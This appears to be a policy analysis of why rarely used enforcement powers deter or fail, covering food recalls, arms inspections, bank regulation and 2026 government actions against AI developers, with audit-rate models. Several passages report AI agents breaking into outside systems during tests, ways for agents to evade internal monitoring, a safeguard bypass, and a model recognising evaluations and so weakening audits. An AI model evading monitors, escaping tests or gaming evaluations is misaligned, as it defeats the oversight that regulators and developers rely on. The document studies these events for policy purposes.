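The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017) gives some reason to doubt that the power's existence made companies act quickly. It examined 30 of these recalls and found that the FDA could not always ensure that they started promptly. The median delay was 29 days, as reported in Food Safety News' *FDA chasing after voluntary recalls but doesn't often take mandatory route* (2018), and the agency had not set a timeline for the company in any of the 30 cases. The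 reviewers picked the cases by judgement, so 29 days may not be typical. They also had no comparable figure from before 2011, so they could not measure whether the power's existence shortened delays.

In 2026 several companies openly refused the FDA's informal requests. One was Raw Farm, a Californian dairy whose raw cheese and milk investigators linked to an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. The outbreak made nine people ill, more than half of them children under five. According to the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026), the company had declined to withdraw its cheese by 15 March and had left a second request unanswered by 30 March. It began a recall on 2 April, 21 days after the first request by Beach's (2026) count, and said it was acting under protest.

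Other refusals lasted longer. Between January and March, California Dairies turned down three FDA requests for a wider recall of milk powder. It recalled part of the powder in April, but the FDA complained in a warning letter on 24 July that some was still on the market (Pilet, 2026, *California Dairies turns down three FDA requests for wider milk powder recall*). In October a smoked-fish company refused to recall sprats made without botulism controls, and the agency warned the public instead (Food Safety News, 2026, *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk*). *FDA issues another warning against Darwin's pet food* (Food Safety News, 2026) reports that a maker of raw pet food refused the same month to recall two lots of cat food that had tested positive for salmonella, and that the Justice Department had gone to court in August to shut the company down. Going to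 court is the slower route that the 2011 law was meant to spare the agency.

Reporters described no formal recall notice in any of these four cases. Members of Congress asked why the FDA had not used its power against Raw Farm, and whether the health secretary's relationship with the company had influenced the decision. *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the agency gave no reason. Weak evidence is another possible explanation. All seven patients who could name a brand had named Raw Farm, but no sample of its cheese had tested positive for the outbreak strain, and the company said it had 14,000 of its own negative tests. This explanation fits the milk powder and the cat food less well, because tests had found salmonella in both.

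A company that receives an informal request also has little to lose by waiting, because the law guarantees it another chance to recall voluntarily if a formal notice arrives. The notice seems to deter much better than the power behind it, and the FDA weakens that power each time it answers a refusal with another request. Refusals may still be rare. Steven Mandernach, who heads an association of food safety officials, told Congress in April that companies had seldom refused a recall during a critical threat to public health, but three of the four episodes became public only after that.

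### Inspections that no government requested

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The suspected country may not refuse the inspection as a whole. The treaty's Executive Council can block a request only if three quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. Otherwise, the inspectors must set out as soon as possible. On paper, this is one of the strongest inspection powers governments have ever agreed to.

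No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors had carried out more than 5,500 routine inspections in over 80 countries by June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society, but these are cooperative visits to check what a government has declared. Challenge inspections existed to uncover weapons programmes that a government had hidden by leaving them out of its declaration.

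Deterrence doesn't fully explain why members didn't request inspections, because they still had serious suspicions to act on. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. Syria is a stronger example. After a chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, partly because it was questionable whether one of the sites was a proper target. The three governments found it easier to launch missiles than to send inspectors, which shows that the inspection power had lost much of its use.

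The treaty organisation assigned blame another way, through a team set up to identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2020 the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to hold government forces responsible for several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

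Governments may have had good reasons for holding back. The accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors found nothing, the suspect could point to an official clean result and request an inspection of the accuser in return. The accuser takes these risks alone, while every member benefits when someone exposes a violation, so each of the more than 190 members can wait for another to act. Private consultations may also have settled some suspicions without outsiders hearing about them, so the record doesn't prove that the power achieved nothing. But the longer nobody used it, the more a first request would have looked like an extraordinary insult, which gave governments another reason to hold back.

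### The inspection that North Korea refused

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can ask for a special inspection when routine visits don't give it enough information. It is known to have used this power twice. In 1992 a new Romanian government invited the agency to examine secret plutonium work done under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator Romanians had overthrown in 1989. That visit is weak evidence about deterrence, because the government wanted the inspectors to find something.

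In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, and its board supported the demand. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was the basis for the inspections. The agency referred the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the country's known plutonium programme and put off the inspection, which never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

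The agency did use its power here, but it could not punish a refusal. It could only report one to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could block a punishment. The episode may also have made the agency more cautious. Syria later refused it full access to sites linked to a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. In 2011 the agency's board declared Syria in breach of its obligations without first demanding a special inspection.

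The disuse has a less discouraging explanation. From 1997 the agency offered countries an additional agreement that routinely gives inspectors wider access on short notice, so it had less need for an exceptional power in countries that accepted. And perhaps no inspection power could have worked on North Korea, since complying would have exposed what it was hiding.

### Regulators that negotiated

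Arms inspectors deal with sovereign states, which are hard to compel. Two financial regulators had clear legal powers and courts to enforce them, but official inquiries found that they had waited too long to act.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission can sue banks and seek penalties for misconduct. In 2018 a royal commission led by Kenneth Hayne, a former judge of Australia's highest court, heard that banks and other financial companies had charged customers for advice they never received, and had charged some people who were dead. His interim report that September found that the securities regulator had rarely gone to court to punish misconduct, and that the prudential regulator, which oversees the soundness of banks, had never done so. For serious breaches by large companies, the usual outcome was a small penalty notice or a negotiated promise to improve, sometimes with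 an agreed press release.

Hayne's inquiry documented the unanswered violations one would expect if firms didn't fear enforcement. The regulator knew about many breaches, partly because companies reported them, and then discussed the remedy with the company. This looks like an enforcement pyramid whose upper levels had fallen out of use. In his final report of February 2019, Hayne told the regulator to start by asking whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach.

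It is less certain that more lawsuits would have prevented the misconduct. Hayne blamed greed and the way banks paid their staff. Maximum penalties were low until Parliament raised them in 2019, so a court victory might not have deterred a large bank. Negotiation can also return money to customers sooner than a trial. An inquiry into misconduct will find the cases where enforcement failed but may miss those where an informal warning was enough, because they leave little trace.

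The same thing can happen over a few years at a single firm, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. When it collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to a review that Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published that April. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement with the bank to fix its management weaknesses and had not finished it when the bank failed.

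A bank that can accumulate so many findings without a sanction has little reason to fix the next problem quickly. Barr's review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, which made it harder for anyone to propose tougher action.

But the review also found that supervisors had failed to see how serious the problems were. They rated management as satisfactory for years while the bank took large risks on interest rates. They held back partly because they misjudged the bank, and a greater willingness to punish would not have corrected that. Barr also blamed the bank's managers and looser rules for banks of its size. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion in one day, and it is hard to say whether an order a few months earlier would have prevented the run.

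### Why some unused powers kept their force

The cases differ in who had to act before a defiant party suffered, and in what acting would cost.

| Power | What starts the penalty or inspection | Who must decide | Response to defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting | Two or three yearly findings of no access | The accounting board; the SEC must then act | China gave access before any ban |
| Food recall, after a formal notice | The company's failure to recall in the time set | The FDA | Two recalls and one order |
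| Food recall, after an informal request | Nothing | The FDA | Weeks or months of further requests and public warnings |
| Challenge inspection | A request by a member government | Any of more than 190 governments | No request |
| Special inspection | A demand by the nuclear agency | The agency, then the Security Council | No inspection of North Korea and no sanctions |
| Court action against Australian banks | A decision to sue | The regulator, then a court | Mostly negotiated promises |
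| Orders against Silicon Valley Bank | A decision to escalate | Several levels of Federal Reserve staff | Findings stayed open |

Making the penalty automatic seems to have helped most. In the delisting case, the penalty would have taken effect unless officials took an unusual step to stop it, while in most of the other cases they had to take an unusual step to impose one. When a regulator would rather avoid a fight, an automatic penalty means that delay hurts the defiant party. The food recall law is only partly automatic, since the FDA may still decline to issue an order after a notice, but a company with two business days to answer can see that a decision is coming.

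Deadlines alone did much less. Challenge inspections have some of the tightest deadlines in international law, but none starts until a government requests an inspection. American bank supervisors generally require a timetable for fixing a problem, yet their findings about Silicon Valley Bank stayed open. A deadline strengthens a threat when the firm faces consequences for missing it, and does so most when the regulator must also act by a set date or explain why it hasn't.

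The effort and risk involved in using a power affect how often regulators use it, as the inspection game would suggest. Sending a letter to a pet-food company takes the FDA little effort, and a shortage of dog treats would not be a serious concern. Accusing another government puts intelligence sources and diplomatic relations at risk. Effort and risk can't be the whole explanation, though, because the FDA has left its easy power unused against companies that refused to comply for months.

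For the same reason, giving the decision to one authority isn't enough. The FDA alone decides whether to order a recall, and it almost never orders one. A single authority does avoid the veto that protected North Korea and the problem of treaty members waiting for each other to act. It also makes clear who is responsible for inaction. Members of Congress knew whom to question about Raw Farm, while nobody in particular has had to explain why there was no challenge inspection.

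The parties that gave way could also do so without severe harm to themselves. China could open its audit files and keep its access to American investors, and Kasel could recall its treats and stay in business, whereas North Korea would have had to reveal a weapons programme. This difference may explain the outcomes as much as the design of the powers does, and the cases are too few and too varied to measure the two separately. The comparison between the FDA's notices and its requests is the most useful, because the agency, the law and the industry are the same in both. When the FDA named the power and set a date, a recall followed within a week in two cases out of three, while companies that received only requests held out for weeks or months.

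## What happened when governments used such powers on AI developers

The best-known halt of a leading AI product before 2026 was in Italy. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. It saw no legal basis for training the chatbot on such data and objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and in April the authority listed the changes it wanted, most of them due by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an age check, and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

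The order almost certainly caused these changes, because they matched the authority's list and came within a month. Its effect on other companies is harder to establish. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023, but the Irish privacy regulator was questioning Google directly at the time, so the company had a reason to wait regardless of what happened in Italy.

### The American halt of June 2026

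Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

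Officials first tried persuasion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Politico described tense calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials. One person quoted by Politico called export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

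Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, "wherever located", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. It did not explain why these two models needed restricting. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026).

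The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and an approved list of organisations. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" but added, "I reserve the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on both models in a letter of 30 June, 18 days after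 imposing them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Costs and missing reasons

The halt took a new product away from its users, and the prospect of such a loss makes threats to halt a model hard to believe. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Those people could still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the new model's improvements. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost more, because Anthropic offered nothing else as capable. Mayer Brown reported that one customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

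Businesses also learned that a government could cut off an AI model overnight. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation, said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that customers would see the same risk in future models from OpenAI and Google. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to hesitate to commit to American AI. Both predictions date from the first days of the halt, and people in the industry had an interest in making them.

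It is unclear whether the halt prevented any harm. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later tested several older and less capable models, including some from other companies, and found that they could also identify the software flaws that Fable 5 had identified, according to Amazon's report. If that is right, the halt removed very little risk, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also wrote that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

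The government has explained its side in much less detail. Just Security noted in June that the administration had published neither the order nor its reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told the House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. Without that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce stopped a real danger or sanctioned a developer whose safeguards were as good as any other developer's.

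In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members who questioned Commerce's criteria also asked whether the department had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before ordering the halt. The officials say Anthropic had a chance to pause the release voluntarily, but Anthropic says it had little evidence on which to decide.

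### The suspicion that Commerce singled out Anthropic

Anthropic and the administration were already fighting over military contracts, and several of the president's technology advisers had publicly attacked the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some people saw the order as further punishment. The order also did not apply to OpenAI's leading models, although they had shown comparable abilities, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

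A grudge may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but it doesn't seem necessary to explain what they did. The complaint came from Amazon and concerned a specific finding, which Anthropic confirmed was real, though it disputed its importance. Anthropic had itself described the underlying model as too dangerous for general release, which made officials' alarm easier to understand. Two weeks later, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but it had reportedly turned down a request first.

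The suspicion affects deterrence even if it is wrong. Developers that believe the halt punished weak safeguards have a reason to strengthen theirs. Developers that think it punished a company for annoying the president will learn to stay on good terms with the White House, which does not improve safety.

### What changed at Anthropic

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says it stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic also announced a team to monitor reports of new bypasses around the clock, and began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. The scale is based on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the bypass works for, how much effort it takes,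 and how easily others could discover it.

Lutnick listed three conditions for lifting the controls, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. In its own list, Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for government research.

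Anthropic clearly built the classifier because of the halt, with the government's help, to address the report that prompted the order. The halt's effect on the other commitments is harder to separate from what Anthropic was already doing. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years, including on Fable 5 before its launch, and it acknowledges that its list combines existing work with new proposals. It had also long supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, if the process was transparent and fair.

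Anthropic could comply without losing much once officials had made clear what they wanted. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return. The case resembles that of the pet-food company that recalled its treats within a week of a formal notice. Both companies had resisted informal requests, and complying with the formal demand did not threaten either company's survival.

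The end of the halt can be read in two ways, as the theory of reputation would suggest. The government may have obtained the safeguards it wanted and then kept its side of the bargain. Or it may have backed down because businesses complained and foreign competitors stood to gain, which is how several news outlets explained the reversal. Under the first reading, a developer that resists in the next dispute should expect a halt to last until it complies. Under the second, it might do better to hold out and let its customers complain.

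### Whether other developers changed their releases

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 when Commerce halted Anthropic's models. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners approved by the administration, saying the government had requested this. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

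The best evidence of general deterrence is how differently the two companies responded. The administration reportedly asked Anthropic to hold back a model, and Anthropic refused. Two weeks later, after the halt, the administration asked OpenAI for something similar, and OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term practice. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote that the showdown with Anthropic had created a "new normal" for companies about to release leading models.

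But OpenAI might well have agreed anyway. A source told reporters that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the halt, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had also invited developers to submit models to the government up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had been more willing than its rivals to refuse the administration's demands, so its refusal is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the halt.

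Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the halt made developers more willing to accept such requests. If OpenAI had a 95% chance of agreeing with that effect and a 70% chance without it, its agreement raises that estimate only to 58%. The percentages are guesses, but agreement from any company already cooperating with the government would be similarly weak evidence. A refusal from a developer that had previously accepted every request, or agreement from one that had always refused, would be more informative.

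Coverage of the following weeks doesn't describe a change in release practice at Google, Meta or xAI. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) predicted that other companies would face the same process. The three companies may have held private talks, or they may have had no comparable model ready for release, so the lack of reported changes doesn't show that the halt failed to deter them.

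The halt probably changed how developers understood the June executive order. Participation was voluntary on paper, but when a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. Using a severe power once had given officials a threat to back a voluntary scheme. Developers learned that consulting the government before a release was safer than not doing so, but they were given no standard for how strong their safeguards had to be.

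### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In the military dispute that preceded the halt, the government used another severe power to win an argument over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use the AI models it bought for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn explains that the designation required the military to stop using the models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work.

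Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, which was made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

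The designation did not quickly make Anthropic give up its conditions. The company went to court and was still fighting more than six months later, although it had far more to lose than in most regulatory disputes. It had given way within hours in June, when refusing would have meant breaking an export-control order. Accepting the Pentagon's terms, however, would have meant abandoning a position it had defended publicly and presumably thought its staff and customers cared about. Parker's work on the "compliance trap" suggests that a severe penalty may achieve little when the target considers the demand itself wrong.

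Other companies soon faced a similar demand. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts saw this as a response to the dispute with Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If other developers now accept unrestricted terms, it will be hard to tell whether they feared a designation, wanted the contracts, or had never objected to the terms.

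The two disputes also show that courts have more opportunity to rule on a lasting penalty than on a short one. Anthropic had time to obtain rulings on the designation, although they conflict. The June halt ended after 18 days, probably too soon for a court to settle whether it was lawful. A government could therefore issue such an order again without knowing whether it is lawful, and a developer would have to decide whether to comply without knowing either.

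### The European Union before and after August 2026

The EU started with its mildest formal power. For a year, its duties on AI developers applied without any penalties, which gives some idea of what duties achieve alone. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, an official said in March 2026 that larger developers were hesitant to share information with the AI Office, including a legally required public summary of their training data. Some smaller developers had been more forthcoming.

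AI developers seem to have cooperated more with the EU as its powers came closer to taking effect. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June to let the EU examine Mythos after months of requests. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing leading models from both companies.

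This evidence is consistent with an existence effect, but each piece has another explanation. Anthropic wanted organisations that defend computer systems to have Mythos, and a cybersecurity agency is an obvious candidate. A company that knows it will have to announce an embarrassing incident has good reason to warn governments first. A count of the developers that had published the required data summary before and after 2 August would be better evidence, because publishing it brings them no commercial benefit.

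The AI Office used its power to request information almost immediately. It sent the first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. That date is consistent with a news report of 26 August and the Commission's statement on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

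Christoph had written that developers were watching whether such requests would be routine or exceptional. The AI Office made more than 30 in the first month, so they will probably be fairly routine, at least as a way to open a conversation. Most went to companies that were not in informal talks with the Office, according to an Agence Europe report cited in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Companies that talk voluntarily may therefore avoid a formal demand, which is how the enforcement pyramid is supposed to reward cooperation. It is equally possible that the Office just wanted information it didn't have.

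### A recall threat without a deadline

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

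Regnier's warning was less specific than the American food regulator's formal recall notices, which usually brought results within a week. Regnier mentioned the recall power but did not identify a model, demand a particular change or set a date. OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably have concluded that a recall was possible but very unlikely that autumn.

According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI disclosed on 1 October that it had warned over 100 organisations of possible intrusions by its agents. The disclosure came three weeks after Regnier's remarks, but OpenAI also faced lawsuits and angry victims. Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, before the Commission had any power to penalise it, so at least that precaution can't have been a response to the EU using its powers.

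The Commission then moved from general questions to the incidents themselves. By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered their voluntarily published documents insufficient. In November it also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

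Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, development and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Faisal reports that Commission officials think the exemption stops applying once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's European users. If a court rejected this view, the Commission would have no power over some of the most alarming incidents so far, and developers would have less reason to fear it during testing. A successful case would confirm that power and give developers more reason to fear the Commission, even if the fine were small.

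By 6 December the Commission had not announced a compelled evaluation, a fine or an order to restrict a model. This is weak evidence of how often it intends to use those powers. If the AI Office carried out compelled evaluations at random times, averaging one a year, the chance of none by early December would be 71%. Even at four a year, the chance would be 25%. The EU record so far is therefore enough to judge information requests, which the Office has used widely, but not the effect of using its stronger powers at any particular rate.

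## How often an AI regulator should audit, compel access and halt

The inspection game gives a break-even audit rate, p* = b/(d(b + f)). A regulator can apply it to AI developers by guessing the values, which nobody knows well. Even rough guesses show that the rate depends heavily on what a developer could gain by breaking the rules (b) and how good the auditors are at detecting violations (d).

### Audit rates for a leading developer

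Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum EU fine is €600 million. It is about to release a model and could save €20 million by skipping a required safety test. Releasing the model a month early, with the testing unfinished, would gain it €200 million in sales. Releasing it three months early, ahead of a rival, would be worth €600 million. For each of these violations, the table shows how likely an audit would have to be at every release to leave the developer indifferent between violating and complying.

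| Gain from the violation | Audits find 80% of violations | Audits find 50% | Audits find 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | 4% | 6% | 16% |
| €200 million | 31% | 50% | No rate is enough |
| €600 million | 63% | 100% | No rate is enough |

The required rate rises almost eightfold from the first row to the second, and it doubles whenever detection halves. If auditors find only a fifth of violations, they can deter a developer from skipping a test but not from racing a rival to market, even if they audit every release.

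Six such developers, each making four major releases a year, would give the regulator 24 releases to cover. If audits detected 50% of violations, one or two a year would deter developers from skipping tests, but it would take twelve to deter them from releasing models a month early. Each audit also has to come within the critical time. A regulator unsure of these values should err towards more audits.

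A credible halt power would reduce the number of audits needed. If a three-month halt cost the developer €3 billion on top of the fine, the share of releases the regulator must audit to deter a release a month early would fall from 50% to 11%. If the developer thought the chance of a halt was only one in five, the share would be 29%. With 24 releases a year, that is about four more audits a year than if the developer were certain the regulator would order the halt.

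### What determines detection

Regulators find more in audits when they have enough staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying a single question at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. If the EU unit could spend a third of its time on audits of that size, it could complete about 20 a year, enough for the twelve in the example but not for all 24 releases. This estimate also assumes cooperation, since Anthropic had agreed to METR's study.

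Deep access can make a small team effective. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR described how two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

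Even with full access, auditors may learn little from a model that suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such suspicion does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. But suppose a test would reveal a dangerous tendency 80% of the time in a model that does not suspect a test and 10% of the time in one that does. If the model suspects a test in 96% of cases, detection falls to about 13%, and the audit rate needed to deter even the €20 million violation rises from 4% to 25%.

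A regulator can partly avoid this problem by examining evidence that the model can't influence during the audit, such as training records, logs of ordinary use inside the company and interviews with staff. Auditors should probably spend more time on this evidence as models become better at recognising tests.

### Occasional demands or continuous supervision

A regulator can compel access when something looks wrong, or it can keep a team on each company all the time, as bank supervisors do with the largest banks. Wills argues for continuous oversight in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. He uses "supervision" to mean the power to gather private information outside a formal investigation, combined with discretion over how to respond. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level.

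Wills proposes a law forbidding developers from using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model unless they submit to supervision. At first, supervisors would mainly spread good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

His main argument is that governments don't yet know which detailed rules to write, and that rigid rules would soon be out of date. Supervision lets officials learn first and tighten their demands quickly if the evidence gets worse. It also lets them see what unannounced abilities a developer's models have and how the developer uses them internally. Audits timed to releases would miss dangers such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during a test.

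In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, because supervisors have great power and sometimes little accountability. He believes AI meets this condition. That is hard to confirm, since governments have barely tried the alternatives on AI developers.

A dedicated team that attends a company's meetings every week gets to know its systems, managers and habits, and is harder to mislead than visitors are. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American bank groups. The same staffing for six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people, around three times as many as the EU's evaluation unit has. At €200,000 per person, this would cost €18–24 million a year, or about 0.02% of the combined turnover of six companies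 like the one in the example. Developers could pay through a levy, as banks often do. Recruiting a hundred people whom the developers also want to hire would be harder than raising the money.

The most common objection is that supervisors may come to favour the company they oversee, which is called capture. They may hope to work there one day, or may adopt the views of the people they see daily. Bank regulators try to prevent this by moving supervisors between firms, making them wait before joining a firm they supervised, and examining the same subject at several firms at once. Moving supervisors means losing some of their knowledge of a company, but this may be tolerable, since the examiners who stopped the Texas thrifts' risk-taking in 1986 had never seen those thrifts before.

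Wills also acknowledges that developers may not know what a supervisor with wide discretion expects of them, and that hackers could target supervisors to get at a company's secrets. Examining model weights only at the developer's offices would reduce the hacking risk. Employees can still evade continuous supervision by talking in private, and supervisors depend on the company to select documents for them because there are far more than they could read. Checking randomly chosen logs and records would therefore remain useful even with a permanent team.

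EU law seems better suited to occasional demands than to permanent supervision, because the Commission has to justify each evaluation and can order one only on limited grounds. Placing a permanent team of supervisors at a developer would probably require the developer's consent or a new law.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Anthropic has voluntarily tried something close to continuous supervision. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators and compared them to bank supervisors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The six-person team has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs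 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

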